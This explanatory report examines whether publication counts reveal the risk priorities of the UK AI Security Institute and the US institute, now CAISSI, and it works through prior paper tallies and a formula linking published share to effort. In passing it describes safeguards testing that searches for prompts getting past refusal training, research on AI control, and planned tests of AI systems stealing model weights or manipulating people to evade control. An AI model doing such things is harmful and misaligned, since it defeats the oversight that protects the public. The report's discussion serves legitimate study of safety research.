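# What government AI institutes' publications show about their risk priorities

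## The institutes, their output and what counts as a priority

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Five other jurisdictions soon followed with institutes or similar bodies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS. These bodies publish research papers, software, test results for particular models and advice to companies, and much of this output concerns a recognisable kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. An obvious way to judge which dangers an institute takes most seriously is to count its publications on each harm. The harm with the most publications may be the institute's top priority, but the count may also reflect which work was easiest to publish.

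### Two institutes, six names

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that had spent four months learning to evaluate frontier models, the most capable of the day. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They reasoned that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. They also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

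For its first two and a half years, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, responsibility for the institute goes to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to house No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. A minister, Ruth Anderson, told the House of Lords that the institute would be part of this new office, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. It is therefore roughly accurate to say that the institute moved to "the prime minister's office", though its formal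 home is the Cabinet Office.

By September the Cabinet Office was publishing the institute's personnel news, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The footer on the institute's website still places it in the old department, even on the page with De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the two directors posted on 30 November.

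The American institute dates from 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Commerce Department new duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) places it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and technical standards. It lists the institute's first tasks as developing standards for testing AI models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), adds mitigating algorithmic discrimination, so bias was part of the initial plans on both sides of the Atlantic.

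The institute was then renamed twice. On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The second renaming came in the autumn of 2026, almost certainly because President Trump ordered that the term "artificial intelligence" be replaced with "super intelligence", or SI, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September. The technology and its legal definition stay the same, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

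By 20 October the National Security Agency was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, with a second S) in a press release on joint guidance (NSA (2026)). Eight days later, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed". Because of the change, a search of American publications for the letters "AI" will now miss some of the newest.

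CAISSI is not a regulator either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations. IAPS treats the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the first institutes. They have influence instead, and they exert much of it in private. The UK institute briefs ministers and security officials and reports weaknesses in models to the companies that built them. Neither activity necessarily produces anything outsiders can count.

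### What the institutes publish

In this report, an output is anything an institute makes public. The clearest example is a research paper. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Tools also count as outputs, and the one the institute singles out when it describes its work is Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations.

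A benchmark is a standardised test that anyone with access can run on many models. DualChem, from October 2026, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it in partnership with the US institute, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. A model evaluation reports how particular models performed. The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and found that it could complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. NIST reports that the US institute has evaluated models including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro.

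Guidance documents advise other organisations on how to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guidance document, which is open for comment until February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Blog posts, the last type, range from substantial research to notices. In May 2026, for example, the UK institute posted news of a partnership with Microsoft under the label "Organisation", which doesn't refer to any risk.

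These kinds overlap. A UK blog post of April 2026 introduces a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of some chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, so the same research can be counted twice. DualChem could be counted as the American institute's output or as Scale's. The guidance that the NSA announced in October comes from several agencies. A simple count also gives a benchmark that took a team months the same weight as a partnership notice.

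The two institutes are also likely to produce different kinds of work. An office inside a standards agency will tend to write guidelines, while the UK institute describes itself as a research organisation and has hired accordingly. A difference between their totals may reflect these roles more than different views about risk.

### The kinds of harm

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is the most useful starting point for sorting the publications. It names six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Merging two of these and adding back one older concern gives six risk types.

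- Cyber risk is the danger that people will use AI to support or carry out attacks on computer systems, from profitable crime to the sabotage of national infrastructure.
- Chemical and biological risk is the danger that a model with real scientific skill will help someone make a weapon; the institute's broader term for the area is "dual-use science", because the same skill has good uses.
- Criminal misuse means the use of AI to commit other crimes, such as fraud or embezzlement.
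- Autonomy risk is the danger that AI systems will slip out of control, or take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- Societal impact takes in the institute's last two areas: the risks that arise as AI spreads through the economy and public life, and the risk that AI will manipulate or deceive the people who use it.
- Bias is the tendency of a system to treat some groups of people unfairly, in its answers or in the reasoning behind them.

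This report adds bias back as a category because the current list has no separate area for it. In 2023, ministers placed "biased outputs and reasoning" under societal impacts, alongside systemic discrimination and threats to privacy. A count based only on today's headings would have no obvious place for work on bias, so it could not show whether that work had shrunk.

The boundaries between categories are also unclear for persuasion. The founding paper lists it both among the abilities that could help malicious actors and among the societal impacts. The research agenda gives it its own area, human influence. The institute's "About" page mentions the manipulation of humans under autonomy, as one way a system might evade control. Each placement makes sense, but they affect where the *Science* study belongs in the list above. The societal impacts and human influence placements would put it under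 societal impact, while the other two would put it under some form of misuse or under autonomy.

Safeguards testing is not on the list of harms because one weak safeguard raises several risks at once. A safeguard is a protection that a developer puts around a model, such as training that makes it refuse dangerous requests or monitoring that spots malicious users. Testers attack these protections to find out how well they hold. When they find a prompt that gets through, nobody has yet come to harm, and the harm that might follow depends on whether the next person asks for malware, a nerve agent, a convincing fake invoice or something else. Counting safeguards alongside cyber and bias would therefore mix protections with harms. It makes more sense to treat safeguards testing as cross-cutting work, along with evaluation methods and general tools like Inspect. The UK agenda makes a related distinction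 between research on specific domains and "generalised" research that applies to many of them.

The distinction doesn't always hold in real projects. For its work on criminal misuse, the UK institute assembled requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle without alerting a company's auditors. Staff reworded these into a large set and ran them on a range of models, and a language model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or refusal. The subject is crime, but the test measures whether the models' refusal training works. DualChem likewise measures both how much chemistry the models know (they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best models about two thirds) and whether they withhold answers. Mostly they did not, even on questions they had identified as potentially dangerous.

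### Three meanings of "priority"

People ask about the institutes' priorities because they disagree about what those priorities should be. The longest-running disagreement is between those who worry most about catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, and those who think governments should first address harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination. The UK government promised to cover both when it launched its institute, saying in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity "losing control of AI completely". IAPS reports that some analysts have since criticised the first institutes for specialising too much, possibly at the expense of fairness and bias or of national competitiveness. Outsiders cannot see how the institutes' staff spend their time, so both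 sides look to the publications for evidence of priorities.

The evidence doesn't fit neatly into the dispute over whether current or catastrophic harms should come first. Cyber work, for instance, covers both crime that is happening now and attacks on infrastructure that could be catastrophic, so a large number of cyber publications supports neither side. Carvao (2025) interpreted the US institute's change from "safety" to "standards and innovation" as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. An evaluation of a Chinese model may reflect that agenda more than any position on which harms come first.

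"Priority" has at least three meanings here. One is what an institute says matters most. The UK institute says it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes notably worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. The American institute says its evaluations will concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But an institute's leading aim need not be to reduce a risk. When NIST (2026) listed the American institute's focus areas in March, the first was the spread of AI through the American economy and another was competition with China.

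"Priority" can also mean the risk type an institute puts the most effort into. Effort share measures this as the fraction of staff time and money that goes to one risk type. A total budget, like the £66 million a year that the UK institute cites, doesn't show how effort is split. A third meaning is the risk type an institute publishes most about, measured by published share, the fraction of its public outputs that falls under one risk type. Only published share can be measured by the public. When does it reflect where an institute puts its effort, or what it believes matters most?

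The amount of work an institute does on a risk may not show how serious its staff think the risk is. British ministers wrote in 2023 that the UK institute would concentrate on research that academia and industry could not or would not do. Its staff might therefore think a risk is serious but spend little time on it because capable people elsewhere are already working on it. That could explain a low level of work on bias, but so could indifference.

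The other gap is between effort and publication. The UK institute lists dual-use science second among its six risk areas, but notes in a footnote that its agenda will not go into the details of that work. An institute might divide its staff evenly between cyber and chemical-biological risk, with each half finishing twenty studies in a year. If it released eighteen of the cyber studies and two of the others, cyber would account for 90 percent of its published studies but half of its staff's work.

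## The case for reading priorities from publication counts

A count would badly mislead anyone studying an institute like that one. But the obvious alternative is to believe what institutes say about their own priorities, and such statements take little effort to write. Someone could add another risk to the AI Security Institute's research agenda in an afternoon. Research takes much longer, and the institute's staff couldn't spend the hours they used testing models on criminal requests on biology as well. Economists call this kind of evidence "revealed preference". When people have limited time or money, their choices are often a better guide to what they want than their words are.

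Research is also hard to fake. An institute could claim to be worried about bias without studying it, but to build up a record of research on bias, it would have to spend years running studies and publishing methods that others could check.

Anyone can also inspect an institute's publications, unlike its staff timesheets. The AI Security Institute dates and labels its blog posts. On 7 July 2026 it posted a case study on using frontier models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform, under "Engineering". A week earlier it had posted a joint statement with Germany, under "Organisation". Readers can use the dates to check whether output changed after a new minister or mandate arrived, and can apply the same counting rules to institutes in London and Washington or to a private company.

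Notices are weaker evidence of an institute's priorities because they take less work than research. The statement with Germany, for example, presumably took some negotiation but no experiments. A publication count is therefore better evidence if it leaves notices out.

When an institute has enough outputs, the absence of a topic can be informative. Suppose that one in ten of its outputs would normally concern bias. The probability of finding none among ten outputs is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so a missing topic means little in a list that short. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) is such a list, covering the ten papers UK AISI was taking to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Among sixty outputs, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

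Changes in publication counts over time may be more reliable than the counts themselves. If an institute always keeps most of its biology work private, its counts will understate that work every year, but a sudden fall would still need explaining.

### Counting to find gaps

The clearest published example concerns companies, and it is now dated. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (a corrected total, after a software fault had left some papers out). Each paper had to relate to making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It also had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. The researchers read titles and abstracts, put each paper in the category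 that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: preventing failures on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
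| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: building systems that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms: building small misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control: limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 | 0% |

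Delaney and colleagues counted companies' papers to help governments and charities decide which research to fund, since they might otherwise duplicate work the companies were already doing. They also asked whether companies had reasons to do more in each area, because the work would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. They found few or no papers, and little prospect of stronger incentives, in model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They suggested that these areas might progress slowly without outside support.

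The design supports that conclusion fairly well, because counting public research comes close to measuring gaps in it. It supports conclusions about the companies' interests much less well, and the two zeros are examples of this. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had helped to produce Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. The search missed such work when, for example, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Senior figures from Anthropic and DeepMind also sat on the board of a foundation that supports research in the area. Delaney and colleagues themselves say that company leaders were more interested than the publication record implies.

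A simpler explanation for the companies' zero papers on control is that the field was new. Only one known paper by anyone had been explicitly presented as control research, so the companies had little time to contribute.

### From gaps to motives

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a bolder argument from publication counts in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. They used a language model to assign each of these 1,178 papers to one of eight categories.

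Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety accounted for about 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The researchers chart the eight categories but do not print their percentage shares. The companies' safety papers concentrated on testing and alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Policy and the effects of products already in use remained low priorities throughout.

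The researchers ran a separate keyword search for papers on areas they considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. It found 67 company papers (4 percent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the universities'). Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural risks such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots.

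Strauss and colleagues infer that business incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first increasingly shape the companies' research priorities. They also write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers", although in their abstract they claim only that companies' attention to bias has waned.

The headline figures are weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet their share was only two percentage points higher. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to outside researchers' lack of data on how people use commercial systems, and to the spread of ideas about existential risk to universities. They may well be right, but then at least three causes could produce the same low number. The percentages are also shares of all generative AI papers, the large majority of which have nothing to do with safety.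 And the search terms could miss relevant work. Those listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses might not appear.

The differences between topics are more persuasive. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies 8, a ratio of more than six to one, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. On accuracy, which covers problems such as invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. Paying customers care a great deal about accuracy, so commercial incentives would produce roughly this pattern.

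Counting citations instead of papers would also have changed the result. The companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but their papers received 119,845 citations, compared with 78,858 for the universities' papers. Citations are probably the better measure of influence on the field. The paper count seems better for measuring priorities, since an institution decides what it publishes but not what other people cite.

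Asking people about their decisions is a more direct way to learn their motives than counting papers. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) did both interviews and a count in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They searched 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, for evaluations of seven kinds of impact, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' own reporting was sparse, and declining on bias and the environment. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures get low priority unless they help with product adoption or compliance, which is evidence about incentives that the 4 percent share of papers can't provide.

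### What gets into the count

The largest tally is a field-wide public dataset from 2026. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (this year's NeurIPS papers are not yet included). A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers based on every paper's title and abstract, then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Interpretability had the most papers, with 657. Tests for dangerous capabilities had 55, and biological risk had 3.

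The compilers mainly conclude that safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and that most of the increase came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. The rise is well supported because the compilers used the same conferences and classifier throughout. The finding about where the increase came from is less secure, since the search for affiliations used a fixed list of organisations and could have missed some.

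The three biology papers are poor evidence of how many people worry about AI and biological weapons. Both institutes list the subject among their priorities, but most of the work on it is unlikely to appear at machine-learning conferences. The dataset leaves out reports, blog posts and workshop papers, and because each paper gets only one topic, a test of a model's biological knowledge could easily be among the 55 on dangerous capabilities. IAPS describes safety evaluations as the central activity of the first institutes, with cyber, chemical and biological misuse as typical subjects. Such evaluations make up little more than 2 percent of the conferences' safety papers.

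A broader collection gives different proportions. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, from the research group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links to papers and blog posts into research agendas. It lists 6 outputs on tests related to weapons of mass destruction, 13 on tests of autonomy and 3 on tests of self-replication. It also lists 22 on control, an area where Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers. The conference dataset has 9 on control for its entire period.

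The review acknowledges that each entry received about two hours of work, that it leaves out most work on misuse and policy, and that it mainly captures problems on which people can already write papers. One commenter, whose organisation appears in the review, complained that three of the organisation's listed outputs had invented titles, though the links were correct. The categories are small enough that three bad entries could matter.

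### Government institutes

No one appears to have published a count of a government AI institute's whole output by risk type. The closest attempts categorize the content of other kinds of government documents.

*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), written by staff at Japan's AI safety institute, compares the UK institute's research agenda with nine other documents, including an ASEAN guide to AI ethics and a South Korean law. Five language models scored the similarity of each pair of documents from 0 to 5 in each of 15 categories of activity. The UK agenda had relatively high scores on safety science and international cooperation, and consistently low scores on methods for identifying AI-generated content.

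The method could in principle be used on publications, but the categories would have to change. One category, "Addressing Societal Risks", covers critical infrastructure, chemical and biological weapons, other dual-use technology and autonomous agents, so an institute could move all of its staff from biology to autonomy without changing category. The study also examines what the UK institute says it will do, which is the kind of evidence that counting publications is supposed to check.

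*Regulating AI* (2026) comes closer to counting risks. It matched the risks mentioned in reports by AI committees in American states to an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Repository, and compared how often each risk appeared in the reports and in the catalogue's sources. The researchers counted every mention, and the reports ran from 5 to 100 pages, so a passing remark in one could count as much as a chapter in another. This is a reasonable way to find out which risks a committee noticed, but it reveals much less about which ones the committee cared about most.

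The UK institute has occasionally sorted its own work by topic. In May 2024, UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced its first technical post on model evaluations, with tests under four headings: cyber, chemical and biological, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Three are risk types and the fourth, safeguards, is cross-cutting; none covers bias. Nine months later, in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would leave bias aside. One post can't establish that the institute had already lost interest in bias, and the institute may have been studying it elsewhere. But the example shows how dated publications could reveal a change in priorities before a minister announces it, or show that an announcement only confirmed a change already under way.

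### Do the critics count?

Several critics say the institutes neglect bias and harm to society. They could cite publication counts as evidence, but they mostly rely on the institutes' mandates.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges six arrangements for governing AI against standards from political theory. He rates the UK institute's legitimacy as "strained", partly because its scope excludes "bias, discrimination, and broader societal harms", which he thinks raises the question of whose concerns it serves. He cites the government's statement on the renaming for the change of mandate. He cites a statement by the AI Now Institute and an article by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa for the criticism, but he doesn't count the UK institute's publications.

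Other versions of the charge are vaguer. IAPS reports that some analysts worry about fairness and bias, but its summary doesn't name them. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* also cites unnamed critics, who say a narrow focus on safety pushes aside economic disruption and inequality. In both accounts, the critics object to the focus the institutes chose, without relying on a tally of the institutes' work.

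The government's statement that its institute will not focus on bias is good evidence of its intentions. Outsiders would still need publication counts to find out whether the institute had ever done much work on bias, and whether that work then stopped.

Rost's claim about broader societal harms is harder to defend, because the UK institute still studies some of them and has published papers on persuasion and sycophancy. Someone who looked only at the renaming would expect no such work. Even a quick look at the publications corrects this inference from the mandate, which is perhaps the best argument for examining them.

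Reuel and colleagues come closest to supporting the critics with numbers. While compiling their tally, they looked at evaluation reports from the UK institute and two private testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity. This suggests that the institute's published tests of companies' models contained little about bias, privacy or environmental impact, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the institute's output. The tally's seven categories also exclude effects that depend on how people use a system, such as changes in trust or inequality, so they would have missed much of the institute's work on society anyway.

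Part of the dispute is over what "AI safety" means. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some people include ethics and bias in the term and others do not. Those who include them will think an institute with no work on bias is failing at part of its job, while the others may think that work belongs to a different public body. The two groups could agree on a publication count and still disagree about whether the institute had neglected anything.

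## The case for discounting the counts

Delaney and colleagues' tally of company papers leaves out unpublished safety research, and they call this "potentially a significant limitation." They give several reasons why research goes unpublished. For example, a safety technique may also make a model more capable, so publishing it could help a competitor or a foreign government. Sometimes the researchers don't want to write a paper.

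Delaney and colleagues suspect that these reasons apply more to some topics than to others, which makes them matter more. Companies can publish most work on interpretability without much worry, but some work on robustness would show attackers how to get past a model's defences. On this view, a publication count mostly measures what people can safely and easily publish, so robustness may be even less neglected than its ten papers suggest.

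The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects staff accounts that suggest how much an organisation's publications could differ from its actual work. Calvin French-Owen, writing about OpenAI, said that its safety staff worked mainly on practical risks such as hate speech and bioweapons, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said the company did publish most of its research relevant to existential risk, though a former colleague, Steven Adler, had met some resistance. If French-Owen and Gao are both right, a count of OpenAI's papers would overstate its interest in existential risk.

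Delaney and colleagues intended their analysis of companies' incentives to compensate for some of this. For instance, companies have a reason to do more work on honesty than three papers would imply, because more honest models would be more useful in medicine and finance. Incentives can suggest whether a count is too high or too low, but not by how much. The analysis also doesn't carry over well to a government institute, which has no product to improve or regulator to satisfy. The nearest equivalent would be to ask which work ministers want and which work security officials would allow the institute to release. The AI Security Institute says that because its work is sensitive, it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives".

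### The objection to counting papers

Other critics would distrust the counts even if institutes published everything, because a blog post and a year-long study each add one to the total. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of testing in areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and human influence, according to a UK government factsheet. Even a count that leaves out notices would give it the same weight as RealityTest, a benchmark on whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

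In October 2024, Stein-Perlman (2024) linked to the company tally in *IAPS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that isn't a paper. In the comments, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea took the tally as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the leading companies. He thought 90 papers (his figure) was tiny compared with everything that appeared in the same period, and guessed that outsiders might have written more than that on unlearning alone.

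Ryan Greenblatt replied that "counting the number of papers isn't going to be a good strategy". He still had some sympathy with Cirstea's conclusion, and thought outside research looked competitive with the companies' and had probably produced more safety progress in total. Lukas Finnveden asked whether this could be true even if the companies did far more safety research than everyone else, but advanced AI's capabilities by even more. Greenblatt said he was comparing only research intended to improve safety, and meant progress weighted by quality.

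Greenblatt himself was the first author of the only control paper that Delaney and colleagues knew of. It would count once in a tally, like any minor follow-up, although it helped define a research area.

But quality, like citations, is a better guide to what research achieved than to what an institution prioritized. An institute could put half its staff on biological risk for a year and get poor results, and biological risk would still have been a priority. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong against Cirstea's inference about who produces most of the field's progress, but weaker against an inference about how one institute divides its effort. Quality is also hard to measure. Stein-Perlman later planned to have safety researchers score companies' papers, but gave up, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers.

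The counts also depended on the definition of a paper. Arthur Conmy, who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research, said in the thread that the data missed about half of it. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had fallen outside the search criteria. He had counted Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but he had not counted DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable in standard.

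Strauss and colleagues partly corrected for this by excluding blog posts that only duplicated papers and by splitting credit among authors' institutions, which cut their sample by around two fifths. Neither step accounts for differences in study size.

### Would money be better?

Critics who object that publications are unequal units tend to prefer evidence from money, staff and mandates. Government statisticians already use budgets in roughly this way. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an international guide to measuring research spending, recommends classifying government research budgets by their primary objective. In its example, a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells to power remote military sites, so the primary objective is defence even though the research is about energy. Someone who read only the resulting papers could easily mistake the objective, and the manual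 notes that the people doing the research are the least likely to supply this information.

Budgets are also imperfect evidence of effort. The OECD prefers figures for what legislatures have approved over what governments have spent, and some approved money is never used. It sorts budgets into fourteen objectives, which include health and defence but nothing as narrow as the misuse of AI in biology.

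Staff time is probably the best measure of effort, if anyone can get the data. A mandate records what a government wants from an institute, which may have little to do with how its staff spend their time.

### A formula for published share

Both objections fit into a simple model. Let eᵢ be the effort share of risk type i. Let yᵢ be the number of outputs that staff finish per unit of effort on that risk, and let rᵢ be the release rate, the fraction of those finished outputs that the institute makes public. If the institute's total effort is E, it spends E × eᵢ on risk i, finishes E × eᵢ × yᵢ outputs and publishes E × eᵢ × yᵢ × rᵢ of them. Dividing by the total for all risk types removes E:

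**Published share of i = (eᵢ × yᵢ × rᵢ) / Σⱼ (eⱼ × yⱼ × rⱼ)**

The objection that counts measure what is publishable is about r. In practice, r also has to cover outputs that an institute releases but the person counting misses. The objection that a blog post shouldn't count as much as a long study is about y, because an institute can finish many blog posts with the effort one study takes.

In this invented example, an institute finishes 100 outputs in a year. Each takes the same effort, so y is equal for all three risk types.

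| Risk type | Effort share | Finished outputs | Release rate | Published outputs | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40% | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 50% |
| Chemical and biological | 40% | 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 5% |
| Societal | 20% | 20 | 0.9 | 18 | 45% |

This institute's staff spent twice as much time on chemical and biological weapons as on society, but its website lists nine times as many publications on society. Counting those publications would therefore mislead a reader about the institute's priorities.

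Under this formula, a count is accurate if y × r, the number of published outputs per unit of effort, is the same for every risk type. The product then cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving eᵢ divided by the sum of all the effort shares. That sum is 1, so published share equals effort share. Conversely, if the two shares match for every risk the institute works on, y × r must be equal across those risks.

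Secrecy therefore distorts the shares only if release rates differ between risks. An institute that released 5 percent of its work on every risk would publish very little, but in the right proportions, apart from chance variation in a small sample. Differences in y and r can also offset each other. If the chemical and biological team in the example split its work into reports a tenth of the size, it would finish ten times as many, and its published share would equal cyber's despite the low release rate.

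Anyone who knew y and r could recover the effort shares by dividing each published count by y × r. In the example, 20/0.5, 2/0.05 and 18/0.9 give the original shares of 40, 40 and 20. But the correction is fragile when the release rate is low. If the institute released three chemical and biological outputs instead of two, the same calculation would give that team 60 out of a total of 120, or 50 percent of the effort instead of 40.

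### When changes are informative

The same equation appears in biology. Researchers who sequence the DNA in a mixed sample of bacteria want to know each species' share, but their methods detect some species more easily than others. In *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019) model this by multiplying each species' true abundance by a fixed detection efficiency. They tested the model on data from mixtures of known composition. As the model predicted, the errors in individual species' proportions varied greatly in size and direction across mixtures, while the errors in the ratios between species were consistent.

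For an institute, the equivalent condition is that y × r stays stable over time within each risk type, even if it differs greatly between types. The ratio of cyber outputs to societal outputs then differs from the ratio of effort by the same factor every year. That factor cancels when one year's ratio is divided by another's, so the published ratio and the effort ratio change by the same proportion.

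A single risk type's published share is less reliable. Suppose that the invented institute finishes 200 outputs the next year, with 35 percent of its effort on cyber, 60 percent on chemical and biological risk and 5 percent on society, and that its release rates stay the same. It publishes 35 cyber outputs, 6 chemical and biological ones and 9 on society. Cyber's published share rises from 50 to 70 percent, although its effort share falls from 40 to 35, because effort moved from societal risk, the most publishable subject, to chemical and biological risk, the least publishable, and this shrank the rest of the published total. The ratio of cyber to societal outputs still tracks effort. It grows by a factor of 3.5, from 20:18 to 35:9, as does the effort ratio, from 2:1 to 7:1.

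A trend in one category is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing two categories is better, but even that fails when publishing habits change for one risk and not the other. In an informal count of research posts on Anthropic's main website, the share about safety clearly fell, but many of Anthropic's safety posts appeared only on a separate site that the count didn't cover. A new publishing delay would also cause a temporary drop in papers on the affected topics, even if nobody had changed what they worked on. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

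### What would settle it

The dispute comes down to facts about three things: the categories, the release rates and the cost per output.

Categories matter because the formula treats each piece of work as belonging to one risk type. The AI Security Institute plans to test whether AI systems can hack into a developer's infrastructure and steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It lists this work under autonomous systems, but the cyber team will help. As with the fuel cells, the work's content and purpose suggest different categories.

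Broad categories can also break the condition for trusting changes. If someone merged the invented institute's cyber and chemical-biological work into "misuse", the release rate for misuse would be 22 in 80 in the first year and 41 in 190 in the second, a fall from about 28 to 22 percent. The rate would fall because the mix of work changed, even though neither team changed its policy. Someone using only the merged category couldn't see this.

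The strength of the first objection depends on the release rates. The UK AI Security Institute does not give details of its dual-use science, which suggests that its rates are unequal, but not by how much. The strength of the second objection depends on the effort per output, 1/y. The institute describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and plans for studies comparing people who have AI models with people who have only the internet. Studies with human participants probably take longer than automated tests, so risks that require them would tend to have fewer outputs for the same effort.

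Outsiders may not need to know the release rates and the staff time per study separately. McLaren and colleagues estimate their detection efficiencies from samples of known composition, then use the estimates to correct other samples. An institute could make a similar correction possible by disclosing how it divided staff time among risk types in a single year. Dividing each risk's published share by its share of staff time would give the relative size of y × r for that risk. Readers could use these figures to correct the counts for other years, provided that publishing habits and the time per study had stayed much the same. The institute wouldn't have to reveal anything about the withheld studies themselves.

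## How to code outputs by risk type

That correction would be useless if two people counted the same year's publications and got different totals for each risk. This could easily happen, because each person has to decide what to collect, what to treat as a single output and which risk it concerns. Social scientists call this kind of sorting "coding", and they write the rules in a codebook, with definitions and examples, so that other people can repeat the work.

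### Making the list

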